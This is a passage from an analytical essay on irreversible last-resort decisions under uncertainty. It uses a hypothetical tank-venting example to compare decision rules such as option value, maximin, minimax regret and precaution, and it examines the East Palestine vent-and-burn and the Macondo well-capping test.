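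Researchers have seldom measured these values in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, described in the OECD chapter, uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the price respondents put on committing now, instead of learning more for a year, was over 75% of what they would pay on average for cleaner water. For the tank, the gain from waiting can be as large as 86 units out of 107, but only because the crew get a perfect answer at no risk.

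### Irreversible losses on both sides

A firm that postpones building a factory usually loses only some income. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) describes most investment as spending that a firm cannot recover but can delay while it waits for information about prices and costs. He later applied the theory to environmental policy, where delay can itself do permanent damage.

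*Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) describes two opposing irreversibilities in its introduction. A policy's sunk costs are a reason to wait, but carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for hundreds of years, and the lasting damage is a reason to act now. Uncertainty can therefore either delay the best moment to act or bring it forward.

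For the tank, the first irreversibility is worth 86 units and the second is worth 119*h*. The advice to "keep options open" therefore clearly supports waiting only when *h* is close to zero.

If the crew could undo the intervention, the same reasoning would favour acting first and learning afterwards. A government can lift a needless limit on pollution, but it may be unable to restore a dead lake. The crew can also let people go home after an unnecessary evacuation. Waiting has option value only when a measure cannot be undone, so people who call for delay because a measure is drastic should say whether they mean that it is irreversible or just expensive or disruptive.

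A measure that slows the danger and does little harm itself can be worth more than its direct effect suggests. Suppose a dangerous tank has an 80% chance of bursting before the crew learn its state. Waiting then has an expected harm of 116 units, compared with 107 for venting at once, so the crew should vent. Now suppose they can spray the tank with cold water, which does 10 units of harm and cannot stop the reaction, but halves the chance of a burst during the wait. Spraying and waiting has an expected harm of 79 units, so it is better than venting at once. Spraying would be useless on its own, since any dangerous tank would still burst eventually, but it gives the crew time to find out whether they need to vent.

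### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

When people expect to learn more later, they have more reason to keep their options open now, which economists call the *irreversibility effect*. It always holds for an all-or-nothing act like venting the tank, in the sense that the prospect of better information can make waiting more attractive but cannot make venting now more attractive. The effect can fail when people choose how much to do.

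Suppose a factory discharges waste into a lake over two years, and nobody can remove the waste afterwards. The lake can absorb either 10 or 20 tonnes, with equal probability, and any more would kill it. Each year, every further tonne is worth less to the factory than the one before (its benefit is the logarithm of the tonnage). If the owners will never learn the limit, they must assume that it is 10, and they do best to discharge 5 tonnes each year. If they will learn the limit after the first year, they do best to discharge 6.1 tonnes in that year, followed by 3.9 or 13.9. They discharge more in the first year because they may learn that the lake can absorb 20. Whichever limit they learn, they still want to discharge some waste in the second year, so being unable to remove waste does not make them worse off. Irreversibility would matter here only if the owners might learn something that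 made them wish they had discharged less.

In 1980, Larry Epstein published a general test for whether the prospect of learning favours caution. It uses the way the benefit of holding back slightly more today depends on what people will believe tomorrow. As Graham-Tomasi explains, better information means that people will revise their beliefs by more, so tomorrow's possible beliefs are more spread out. If the benefit is a convex function of those beliefs (a curve that bends upwards), spreading them out raises its average, and the prospect of learning favours caution. If the function is concave, the prospect of learning favours doing more now. If it is neither, the test is inconclusive.

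*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the irreversibility effect is more common than economists had thought, and that Epstein's test applies to more problems. The effect holds whenever information is worth more to people in a more flexible position, but it fails if people are very unwilling to consume less in one period in return for more in another.

Attitudes to risk can matter too. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) consider a product whose use may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how severe the damage is. The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on how much people should use today. They can cut back later if the news is bad, which makes using the product now less dangerous. But if the news is good they will use more later, and the new risks they will then take on are a reason to use less now.

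Gollier and colleagues show that scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's *prudence* is more than twice their *risk aversion*. Risk aversion (−*u*″/*u*′ for a utility function *u*) measures how much people dislike a gamble compared with receiving its average for certain. Prudence (−*u*‴/*u*″) measures how much extra they save when the future becomes riskier. Few decision-makers could say whether they meet this condition. Expecting to know more next year is therefore a weak argument on its own, both for restricting a gradual activity now and for leaving it alone.

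A crew that can open the valve partway also has to choose how much to release. If they can learn how the contents behave from a small release, waiting is no longer the only way to get information. The results above don't cover that case, because they all assume that people learn the same amount whatever they do.

### Timing when the state stays hidden

In the simplest models, people wait once and then know the truth. Basei and colleagues instead consider a planner who learns gradually, is never certain, and can cut emissions only once, permanently and at a fixed cost. The damage from each unit of pollution fluctuates at random around a trend, which either rises or falls at a rate *α*. The planner cannot observe the trend, but watches the damage and updates a belief that the trend is rising. This belief changes faster when 2*α*/*σ* is larger, where *σ* is the size of the random fluctuations.

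The best policy is to cut emissions as soon as the belief reaches a threshold, which rises over time. A planner might therefore be right to act at a belief of 70% this year, but wrong to act at the same belief ten years later. Basei and colleagues interpret this as the planner wanting more certainty before acting as more information comes in. Their equations also suggest a simpler reason. In this model, a planner who reaches a given belief later does so when current damage is lower, so cutting emissions saves less. If the belief stays below the rising threshold for long enough, the planner will probably never act.

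The two sources of uncertainty in the model have opposite effects on timing. In the numerical examples, larger random fluctuations make the planner act later on average, as the standard theory of option value predicts. A larger gap between the two possible trends makes the planner act sooner, even though it also makes the future harder to predict. One reason is that the planner can tell two very different trends apart more quickly. These averages include only the cases in which the planner eventually acts. Still, they show that greater uncertainty alone isn't enough to justify delay. A crew needs to know whether its gauge has become noisier or the possible states of the tank have moved further apart.

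In Garcia's model, a policymaker knows that a stock of natural capital, such as a fishery, is declining on average, but has only a noisy signal of its current level. A costly policy would freeze the stock at that level. The policymaker adopts the policy once the estimated stock is high enough, and a noisier signal lowers this threshold. Garcia concludes that incomplete information does not justify delaying protection.

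That conclusion does not carry over easily to emergencies. Garcia's policymaker acts on good news, like an investor who sells a share when its price is high, whereas a crew vents on bad news. The result also arises partly because Garcia measures the threshold by the policymaker's median estimate of the stock. In this model, a less certain estimate with the same median gives a higher average payoff from acting, because very large stocks raise the average more than very small ones lower it.

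Garcia's results on learning over time are more useful. When the policymaker's estimates are becoming more accurate, the threshold starts high and falls, because waiting early on brings better information. When the estimates are becoming less accurate, the threshold starts low and rises, because waiting is less attractive at the start. The threshold also falls as a deadline for acting approaches.

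As in the first of these cases, the crew's threshold falls as they run out of tests. The planner in Basei and colleagues' model should instead demand more certainty as time passes. So there is no general rule that people should become more or less willing to act the longer they have waited. A crew that has waited an hour should consider what they are likely to learn in the next ten minutes, and how likely a dangerous tank is to burst in that time.

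## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

So far the crew have had a single, uncertain probability. Suppose instead that the alarm has sounded but may be broken. If it is broken, the sound is not evidence of danger, and the chance that the tank is dangerous is still 2%. If it works, and is slightly more reliable than the crew had assumed, the chance is 15%. One engineer believes the first account and another the second, and nobody has any basis for saying how likely the alarm is to be broken. The intervention threshold of 10.5% lies between the two figures, so the crew cannot use it until they decide how to handle a range of probabilities.

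### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, which people can express in numerical probabilities, from *uncertainty*, which they cannot. According to Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Knight thought uncertainty prevailed when people had no statistics on similar events, when the events were in some sense unique, or when people faced an important decision they would make only once. A last-resort intervention can meet all three conditions.

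Frank Ramsey and later Leonard Savage held that people reveal probabilities through the bets they are willing to make. Savage proved that anyone whose choices follow a short list of rules acts as if they had given every event a probability, even an event without statistics. On this view, the crew should average the two engineers' figures, weighting each by how much they trust the engineer who gave it. If they trust both equally, the average is 8.5%, and they should keep the valve shut.

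Ellsberg's 1961 article describes choices that break Savage's rules. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and a second holds 50 of each. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Most do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather bet on the second urn. No probabilities fit these choices, because red and black would each need a chance below 50% in the first urn, and the two chances must add up to 100%.

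Ellsberg got his evidence by asking hypothetical questions of people, many of them economists and statisticians, although he also cites a nearly identical experiment with similar results. He was most struck that many respondents, including Savage, kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict with the rules.

Ellsberg attributes these choices to *ambiguity*, which depends on how much information people have, how reliable it is and how consistent it is. Ambiguity can be high even with plenty of evidence, if the evidence conflicts. He also gives the main objection to paying special attention to the worst case, which is that a good estimate already weights bad possibilities by how likely they are, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. His cautious decision-maker replies that he would back his best estimate if he were betting pennies, but that when the stakes are high and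 the estimate rests on very little information, he also wants to know how badly each option might turn out if the estimate is wrong.

### Maximin and minimax regret

The standard way to make this caution precise is *maximin expected utility*. It comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. The decision-maker has a set *C* of probability distributions instead of a single one, and gives each option *f* the value

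min E<sub>*P*</sub>[*u*(*f*)], taken over every *P* in *C*

where *u* is the usefulness of an outcome and E<sub>*P*</sub> is its average under the distribution *P*. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest value. For the crew, this means calculating the expected harm of each option at every probability in the range and choosing the option whose worst figure is lowest.

Savage discussed a different rule, *minimax regret*. The *regret* of an option is the extra harm it does compared with the best option available, and the decision-maker chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Savage measured regret separately for each hidden state. By that measure, leaving a dangerous tank alone has a regret of 850 and venting a safe one has a regret of 100, so the crew should vent however unlikely the danger is. If the crew know the range in which the probability lies,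 they can use it by calculating regret from the expected harm at each probability in that range.

| | Expected harm at 2% | Expected harm at 15% | Worst expected harm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 20 | 150 | 150 | 42.5 |
| Vent it | 101 | 107.5 | 107.5 | 81 |

Maximin and minimax regret recommend different actions here, even though both use the same evidence and estimates of harm. Under maximin the crew should vent, because the worst-case harm is 107.5 if they vent and 150 if they leave the tank alone. Minimax regret favors leaving the tank alone, which has a maximum regret of 42.5, compared with 81 for venting.

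Suppose a third engineer says the chance of danger could be as high as 40%. Leaving the tank alone then has a worst expected harm of 400 and a largest regret of 280. Venting has a worst expected harm of 120, and its largest regret is still 81. Both rules now favour venting, although nobody has taken another reading.

The expected harm of either option rises with the probability of danger, so maximin amounts to comparing the top of the range with the 10.5% threshold. Minimax regret amounts to comparing the midpoint with that threshold, as the crew would if they trusted both ends of the range equally. With a lower end of 2%, the rules disagree whenever the upper end is between 10.5% and 19%. An engineer who raised the upper estimate from 15% to 20% out of caution would reverse the decision under minimax regret.

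### Arguments for and against the two rules

Gilboa and Schmeidler support maximin by proving that a person's preferences fit the rule exactly when they meet five conditions, all but two of which are standard in decision theory. The first unusual condition, *uncertainty aversion*, requires that someone who is indifferent between two options like a random mixture of them at least as much as either. Ellsberg's first urn shows why this might be reasonable. A bet on red or on black has an unknown chance of winning, but tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives an even chance whatever the urn contains. The second, *certainty independence*, is the condition that if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both in the same proportion with the same sure result should not change the preference.

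The theorem shows that maximin is a coherent way to choose, but not how the crew should set the range. Under maximin, the decision depends on the top of that range. The crew would vent if ten engineers said 2% and one said 15%, just as they would if all eleven said 15%. Whoever can add a high estimate to the list therefore controls the decision, and a manager who would rather lose the farmers' crops than his factory has a reason to find one.

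Minimax regret uses both ends of the range, but its result can depend on an option that nobody takes, which the crew would find hard to explain to the farmers. Suppose the crew could also inject an inhibitor, a chemical that slows the reaction. The first engineer thinks this would do 110 units of expected harm, and the second thinks 50. The largest regrets are now 100 for leaving the tank alone, 90 for the inhibitor and 81 for venting. Under this rule the crew should vent, but they should have left the tank alone if the inhibitor had not been in stock.

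Both rules also depend on which figures the crew treat as unknown. If they have never vented such a tank, venting might work anywhere from 45% to 95% of the time. The worst expected harm of venting then rises from 107.5 to 182.5, and maximin favours leaving the tank alone. Worst-case reasoning supports venting here only if the crew are confident that it works at least two-thirds of the time.

Ellsberg suggests a compromise that takes a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case. If the crew's best estimate is 6%, the expected harm is 60 for leaving the tank alone and 103 for venting. In the worst case, the figures are 150 and 107.5. The crew should vent if they give the worst case slightly more than half the weight. An advantage of this method is that the crew must state how cautious they are being, but no theory determines what the weight should be.

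The definitions in *Objective and Subjective Rationality* help separate what the evidence has settled from what the decision rule adds. A choice is objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if it is at least as good in the worst case. When the range is 2–15%, neither venting nor leaving the tank alone is objectively rational.

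A test can change that. Suppose the crew have the second instrument described earlier, which gives a positive reading for 80% of dangerous tanks and 10% of safe ones. They apply Bayes' rule to each end of the range. A positive reading moves the range to 14–59%, entirely above the threshold, and a negative reading moves it to 0.5–3.8%, entirely below. In either case all the rules agree, so spending ten minutes on the test would be more useful than debating whether to use maximin.

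However, the crew should not exaggerate their ignorance. If they say the chance of danger could be anything from 0 to 100%, no reading with a known error rate can narrow that range, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 0 or 100%. Under maximin, they would still vent after a hundred negative readings.

### Plans that hold up across many models

Planners who face deep uncertainty often try to improve the options instead of choosing a rule. One method is Robust Decision Making, developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues. Analysts use many computer experiments to create a large set of scenarios and test candidate actions against them (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, 2013).

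Analysts run a candidate plan through a model many times under different assumptions. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, change it to deal with them, and test it again. Decision-makers then compare the resulting plans. They still have to judge how likely the remaining failure conditions are, but they no longer have to agree on any other probabilities.

The crew could do a small version by hand. As before, they can spray the tank with cold water while they wait to learn its state, which does 10 units of harm and halves the chance of a burst. They consider three probabilities that the tank is dangerous and two reaction speeds. An unsprayed dangerous tank has a 20% chance of bursting before they learn its state if the reaction is slow, and an 80% chance if it is fast. The table shows the expected harm in all six cases.

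| | 2%, slow | 2%, fast | 15%, slow | 15%, fast | 40%, slow | 40%, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 20 | 20 | 150 | 150 | 400 | 400 |
| Vent it now | 101 | 101 | 107.5 | 107.5 | 120 | 120 |
| Spray and wait | 15 | 20 | 45 | 84 | 104 | 206 |

Spraying and waiting is at least as good as any other option in five of the six cases. The exception is when danger is likely and the reaction is fast. With a fast reaction, venting at once is better if the chance of danger exceeds about 20%. The crew could therefore improve their plan without agreeing on the probability of danger, by continuing to spray but agreeing to vent immediately if the temperature of the steel starts to climb faster than a set rate.

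Haasnoot and colleagues use a method called *adaptive pathways* to plan a whole sequence of actions. Any action may stop meeting its objectives as conditions change. The researchers call the point at which this happens an *adaptation tipping point*, and its likely date the action's "sell-by date". Planners first define success, then list possible actions and estimate the sell-by date of each in many scenarios. They then join the actions into a map like a metro map, where each route is a possible sequence and each station is a point at which planners can change to another action.

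Next they choose a few preferred routes and decide how to stay on them. They pick *signposts*, which are facts to monitor, and *triggers*, which are the values of those facts at which they should change what they are doing. The final plan lists what to do now, what to do to keep later routes open, and what can be postponed.

Haasnoot and colleagues apply the method to the water system of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Their scenarios have the sea rising by 35–85 cm by 2100 and the Dutch population either falling to 12 million or growing to 24 million. They estimate that the current policy will be adequate for about 30 years, and that modest improvements will add another ten. Their map also shows that some choices close off others. The Dutch could control flooding around the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water, by building big pumps and keeping the lake at its present level.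 They would then lose the option of raising the level to store more water for droughts.

The delta study is only an illustration. It makes many simplifications, and its sell-by dates rest partly on expert judgement. Haasnoot and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to show that any planning method works, since nobody can observe the same region under two plans at once.

Both methods are poorly suited to emergencies in which the only remaining choice is whether to take a single final step. The Dutch have decades to watch the sea and can build a higher dike if the first is too low, but the crew cannot undo their decision once they have vented the tank. If they can only vent the tank or leave it alone, running more models only shows more precisely the conditions under which each choice is wrong. The methods are more useful earlier, when the plant's owners can still install a water supply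 for cooling, fit a second gauge or agree on a trigger. They can also show that other options remain when someone has presented one as the last.

### The precautionary principle

Many people would respond to deep uncertainty with the *precautionary principle*, which has weak and strong forms. In a footnote to *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) quote the Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The crew already follow this rule when they vent a tank that is probably safe.

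Taleb and colleagues defend a much stronger version. They argue that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public as a whole without near-certainty that it is safe, and that its proponents must supply the proof. They restrict the principle to *ruin*, meaning total and irreversible loss that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction.

Taleb and colleagues first argue that a gambler who keeps taking a small risk of losing everything will eventually lose everything. If an action has a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 repetitions and over 99% after 50,000. They apply this argument even to a risk that someone expects to take only once, because if it is reasonable to take the risk once, it will seem reasonable to take it again.

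The second argument is that ruin is an infinite loss, because it destroys the entire future. Even a tiny probability of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not work. A lack of evidence is not reassuring either, since the first clear evidence of ruin would arrive too late.

These arguments do not apply to the tank, because a burst would be terrible for the people nearby but the harm would not spread. Taleb and colleagues recommend ordinary risk management for local harm, and they consider the risks of small amounts of nuclear energy to be local. They think genetically modified crops should face severe limits because the crops can spread and cross with wild plants. This conclusion depends heavily on the claim that the harm could be global, and critics can reject that claim while accepting the mathematics of ruin.

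Sunstein's main objection is that the strong principle forbids every option. Venting the tank could kill the neighbours, but so could leaving it alone, and nobody can prove that either is safe. In his view, people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they may worry about a new technology but not about the harm it would prevent.

Taleb and colleagues reply that the principle covers only ruin, so it leaves people free to take ordinary risks. Crossing the road is an ordinary risk because people look before they step out, and if one of them is killed, the accident doesn't spread to everyone else. They also criticise Sunstein for attributing precaution to a false belief that nature is benign. Their own case for precaution relies on nature's long record of surviving small changes, which they take as evidence that familiar variations do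 not lead to ruin.

This answers the charge that precaution would stop people from doing anything, but it does not help when both acting and not acting might cause ruin. Suppose an intervention has a one in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation and doing nothing has a one in 1,000 chance. If ruin is infinitely bad, both options have infinite expected harm, and the argument gives no way to rank them. People should prefer the smaller chance, but that requires estimating and comparing probabilities, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary. The same difficulty affects proposals to stop an AI system by nuclear or internet-wide measures, which could themselves devastate whole societies.

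Taleb and colleagues recognise that preventive action can create new systemic risks. They advise removing the source of a threat instead of adding something new to counter it, and they compare overreacting to a local harm with having dangerous surgery for a benign growth. Their advice gives the crew some reason to distrust an untested inhibitor. It is less helpful for judging venting, which removes the pressure from the tank but puts the gas into the air. In general, removing something is safer only if little else depends on it.

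Sunstein proposes a narrower *anti-catastrophe principle*. When one outcome would be catastrophic and officials cannot assign probabilities, they may sensibly follow maximin and choose the option with the least bad worst case. They should first ask how much worse the catastrophe is than the worst outcomes of the other options, and what they would give up to avoid it. For the tank, the worst outcomes average 1,000 units of harm for leaving a dangerous tank alone and 150 for venting it, so maximin favours venting. But if the chance of danger is really 2%, venting adds 81 units of expected harm. Officials must still judge whether that added harm is acceptable, and their answer will again depend on how likely they think the danger is.

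### When to act under Knightian uncertainty

Unknown probabilities also affect when people should act. In *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, Delaney (2022) studies an investor who can pay a fixed cost for a project whose value fluctuates. The investor does not know the project's true growth rate and, as under maximin, assumes the worst of a set of possible rates.

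If the investor receives the whole payoff at once, this kind of uncertainty leads to earlier investment, because investing ends the exposure to the unknown growth rate. Delaney cites other studies in which the project pays a continuing stream of income. In those studies, more uncertainty can delay investment, because the investor remains exposed to it after investing.

Delaney adds a lag between the decision and the payoff. Suppose the project costs 100, its value is expected to grow by 10% a year with a volatility of 20%, and the investor discounts later payoffs by 20% a year. A cautious investor fears that the value may shrink by 10% a year instead. Delaney's formula gives the following values at which each investor should commit.

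| Lag before the payoff | Investor who is sure of 10% growth | Cautious investor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 235 | 116 |
| 5 years | 142 | 191 |
| 10 years | 86 | 315 |

Without a lag, the cautious investor commits much sooner, but if the lag is five years or more, they wait for a higher project value, because that value may fall before the project pays anything.

These figures are for an investor seeking a gain, so the crew, who are trying to prevent a loss, can't use them. But the same distinction matters to the crew. If venting reliably ends the danger within minutes, caution about the unknown is a reason to vent early. If the gas may contaminate the soil for decades, or if nobody knows whether venting will work, much of the uncertainty will remain after venting, so caution is a weaker reason to vent early.

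The chance of a burst during the wait is often unknown as well. Suppose the chance of danger is between 2% and 15%, and the crew will learn the tank's true state if they wait. A dangerous tank has between a 10% and an 80% chance of bursting before they learn it. In the worst case, waiting has an expected harm of 124.5 units, compared with 107.5 for venting now, so under maximin they should vent. Under minimax regret they should wait, because waiting is at most 17 units worse than the best choice, while venting now can be 96 units worse. If they established that a dangerous tank's chance of bursting was below two-thirds, they should wait under both rules.

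## Four physical emergencies in which the inside could not be seen

People have faced the crew's problem with real tank cars, oil wells and reactors, and investigators have sometimes worked out afterwards what was happening inside. In East Palestine, Ohio, officials burned the contents of five tank cars because they feared an explosion. Federal investigators later found that the cars were not about to explode. At the Macondo oil well, scientists correctly interpreted an ambiguous pressure reading. At the Fukushima Daiichi and Three Mile Island nuclear plants, misleading instruments made badly damaged reactors look safer than they were.

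### East Palestine

On the evening of February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, near the Pennsylvania border, and 38 cars left the track. Five of them carried vinyl chloride, a toxic, flammable gas shipped as a liquid under pressure and used to make PVC plastic. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Hazardous Materials Release*, the derailment did not puncture these five cars. But fires heated four of them over the next day, and they released vinyl chloride through their *pressure-relief devices*, valves that open when the pressure inside gets too high.

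Responders could not see whether the vinyl chloride in any car had begun to *polymerise*. Polymerisation joins small molecules into long chains and gives off heat, which speeds up the reaction. In a closed tank, the pressure can rise until the steel bursts.

Stephens (2023), in *NTSB East Palestine hearing centers on decision to vent and burn*, explains why the railroad's experts suspected such a reaction. More than 90 minutes after the fire had burned out, one car's relief device began venting vinyl chloride violently and continued for 70 minutes. The car's temperature readings were also rising. With no fire nearby, a reaction inside was a plausible source of the heat. The manufacturer, OxyVinyls, also warned in its safety data sheet that too much heat could lead to an explosion.

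Other evidence suggested the cars were safe. OxyVinyls told Norfolk Southern several times that it doubted any car was polymerising, since stabilised vinyl chloride was unlikely to do so under the conditions the railroad had described. Later readings showed the suspect car was cooling. The releases had stopped on the afternoon of February 4, and no car burst in the two days that followed. OxyVinyls said only accurate temperature readings could settle the question, but the contractors said they could not take them safely.

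The railroad considered three other ways of dealing with the cars. Workers could put them back on the rails and unload them elsewhere, unload them where they lay, or weld a valve to each car and drill through the steel. Its experts rejected all three because of the damage they could see and the further damage they feared. Robert Wood, the railroad's director of hazardous materials, told the hearing that a *vent and burn*, in which a crew blows holes in a car and sets fire to the contents, was "the very last alternative".

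According to the NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024), the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, also regards a vent and burn as a last resort, for use when a tank car is about to fail. Whether one is justified under that rule depends on how soon the car is likely to fail as well as on the alternatives. The three rejected methods did not include leaving the cars in place and continuing to measure their temperature, and a cooling car gives little sign of being about to fail.

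On February 6, the railroad and its contractors recommended a vent and burn to the unified command, the group of agencies running the response, and nobody objected. Keith Drabick, the town's fire chief and the incident commander, had 13 minutes to decide, because weather and nightfall would complicate the preparations if he took longer. He agreed and widened the evacuation zone. At 4:37 that afternoon, a contractor opened all five cars and ignited the vinyl chloride, sending black smoke over the town.

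Neither the derailment nor the response caused any reported injuries. The burn may have spread dioxins, which can cause cancer, and residents still worry about their health. Insurance Journal's *Norfolk Southern and OxyVinyls Reach Agreement on $600M Settlement* (2025) puts the railroad's spending on environmental cleanup at more than $1 billion, and Fortune reports that the railroad also agreed to pay residents $600 million. Both figures cover the whole derailment, including chemicals that spilled or burned before crews vented the five cars, so they do not measure the collateral harm of the vent and burn alone.

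### Whether the decision was wrong

In June 2024 the NTSB concluded that the burn had been unnecessary, and that the railroad and its contractors had created "unwarranted urgency" by telling Drabick, the commander, that the cars might burst from polymerisation. The Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024) quotes NTSB investigator Paul Stancil as saying the available evidence should have led the railroad and its contractors to reconsider. Lazar distinguishes what the facts justify from what a person's evidence justifies. On that distinction, Drabick's decision may have been reasonable given what his advisers told him, even though their recommendation was unreasonable given what they knew.

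The railroad still defends the recommendation, mainly by arguing that the relief devices were not working and that their behaviour showed dangerous pressure building inside the cars (Norfolk Southern, 2024). It adds that the advice came from two of the only three firms in the country certified by the Chlorine Institute, an industry body, to handle vinyl chloride emergencies.

A relief device may go quiet because the pressure has fallen, or because the device has jammed while the pressure keeps rising. The temperature helps to tell these apart, since a runaway reaction gives off heat and the vapour pressure of a liquefied gas falls as the liquid cools. A jammed device is therefore alarming on a car that is getting hotter and much less so on one that is cooling. The railroad could reply that a reading from outside might miss a hot spot deep in the tank. This is a fair reason to doubt the readings,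 but it doesn't justify ignoring them.

The contractors also feared that the wreck had damaged the cars in ways the temperature could not reveal. Drew McCarty, who headed the railroad's lead contractor, said that his crews never got close enough for a detailed inspection, and he called the unknown damage "a serious X factor". Cooling lowers the pressure on cracked steel but does not repair it. Hidden damage was a good reason not to lift the cars or drill into them, but a weaker reason against leaving them alone for another day.

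A rough calculation with invented error rates shows how much the cooling should have mattered. Suppose a commander thought after the 70-minute release that a runaway reaction was as likely as not. If a car with such a reaction would show falling temperatures 5% of the time, and a car without one 90% of the time, the cooling would lower his estimated probability of a reaction from 50% to about 5%.

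A belief of 5% could still have justified the burn, because an explosion might have killed people in the town and a commander could reasonably have set his threshold for intervening as low as 2%. But that reasoning applies only if he could learn nothing more. By the rule for waiting in an earlier section, he should have waited for a definite answer unless a reacting car had more than about a 37% chance of bursting before the answer came. The recommendation to burn at once therefore depended on a high chance of an early burst, and two quiet days and a falling temperature were evidence against that.

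The 13-minute deadline was based on the weather and daylight, not on how soon a car might burst. If Drabick had missed it, the crew would probably have had to prepare in the dark or wait until morning. Either would have carried some risk, but he could have compared that risk with the risk of the burn. When an adviser sets a deadline, the person deciding should ask what will happen if it passes. A deadline for starting work is easy to mistake for the time when disaster is expected, especially when everyone in the room already fears an explosion.

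The evidence also differed from car to car. The fear of a reaction centred on one car, and Stephens reports that the relief devices may have emptied or nearly emptied three of the five. There was a reason to treat the cars together, because an explosion in one could have broken open its neighbours. But a commander who had asked for the evidence on each car separately would have seen how little evidence of danger there was for some of them.

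### The missing dissent

Drabick did not know that OxyVinyls doubted the danger. Norfolk Southern had heard those doubts but did not pass them on, and the NTSB lists this failure among the causes that made the release worse. The railroad replies that nothing prevented OxyVinyls from giving its opinion at the command centre.

OxyVinyls might have done more, but Drabick could not ask about a disagreement that nobody had mentioned. The people who knew about it were recommending the burn, and the others in the meeting had little basis for objecting. Silence in a meeting is evidence of agreement only if the people present know the reasons for disagreeing and feel able to give them. Here the silence added almost no evidence for the recommendation, though to a fire chief it may have looked as if everyone in the room agreed.

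Drabick told the hearing that he would have liked to know about OxyVinyls' doubts, but that they probably would not have changed his decision. He would also have had reason to treat them with caution, because OxyVinyls had an interest in denying that its product was about to explode, and its own data sheet included a warning about that danger. The doubts would have been most useful if they had led him to ask for the latest temperatures and what they implied, because he could then have judged the evidence without deciding which company to trust.

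The accident began when a wheel bearing on another car overheated and eventually broke its axle. The railroad had underestimated the heat in that bearing, and within three days it also overestimated the danger in a tank car. Stephens (2024), in *NTSB issues 31 new recommendations in wake of East Palestine wreck*, reports that the bearing was on fire but set off no critical alarm at two trackside detectors. The Los Angeles Times adds that one detector did send an alert about a raised temperature, but the only analyst on duty did not see it. The railroad's rules did not require any action after a single raised reading.

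### Macondo

The Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months. In July BP, which operated the well, installed a *capping stack* on the sea floor, about 1,500 metres down. This was a set of valves that could close the well.

Closing the valves could have made the spill much worse. If the blowout had damaged the steel casing that lined the well, the rising pressure might have forced oil into the surrounding rock. The oil could then have broken through the sea floor, where no valve could stop it.

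An earlier failure had strengthened this fear. In May, BP had tried to stop the flow by pumping heavy drilling mud into the well, but the oil kept coming. One explanation was that the mud had escaped through discs in the casing designed to burst under high pressure. Another was that the flow was too strong. The theory about the discs was untested, but it had already shaped the response for weeks. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the spill, describes how concern about the discs turned BP and the government away from closing the well and towards collecting the oil with ships.

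Before closing the valves, the government's scientists and BP agreed on pressure limits that would determine how long the test could run. If the pressure at the cap stayed below 6,000 pounds per square inch (psi), a serious leak was likely, and BP would have to reopen the well within about six hours. Above 7,500 psi, the casing was probably sound, and the test could run for 48 hours. Between those figures, the result was uncertain, and the test could run for 24 hours while the scientists looked for other signs of a leak.

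BP closed the last valve on July 15, and the flow stopped. The pressure rose and then levelled off at around 6,600 psi, in the uncertain range. Some of the government's scientists thought the well was leaking and wanted to reopen it.

Another possible explanation was that the well had been emptying its reservoir for 86 days, which would have lowered the pressure even in an undamaged well. Paul Hsieh, a hydrologist at the US Geological Survey, worked through the night on a computer model to find out whether this effect was large enough. In the version he published later that year, *Computer Simulation of Reservoir Depletion and Oil Flow from the Macondo Well*, the pressure where the well met the reservoir fell from 11,850 psi before the blowout to 9,400 psi just before the valves closed, then recovered to only 10,300 psi.

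Because of the weight of the oil in the well, the pressure at the cap is roughly 3,400 psi lower than in the reservoir. With a sound well, the pressure at the cap would therefore have been about 8,400 psi if the reservoir were full, but at most about 6,900 psi with the reservoir depleted. The limits set before the test allowed too little for depletion, so even a sound well could not reach the pressure required to pass.

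Hsieh's first results showed that both a leaking well and a sound one could produce the pressure reading, so it was weak evidence for either. The way the pressure changed afterwards was more informative. A leak would tend to hold the pressure down or make it fall, while in a sound well it would keep rising, more and more slowly, as oil flowed towards the well from distant parts of the reservoir.

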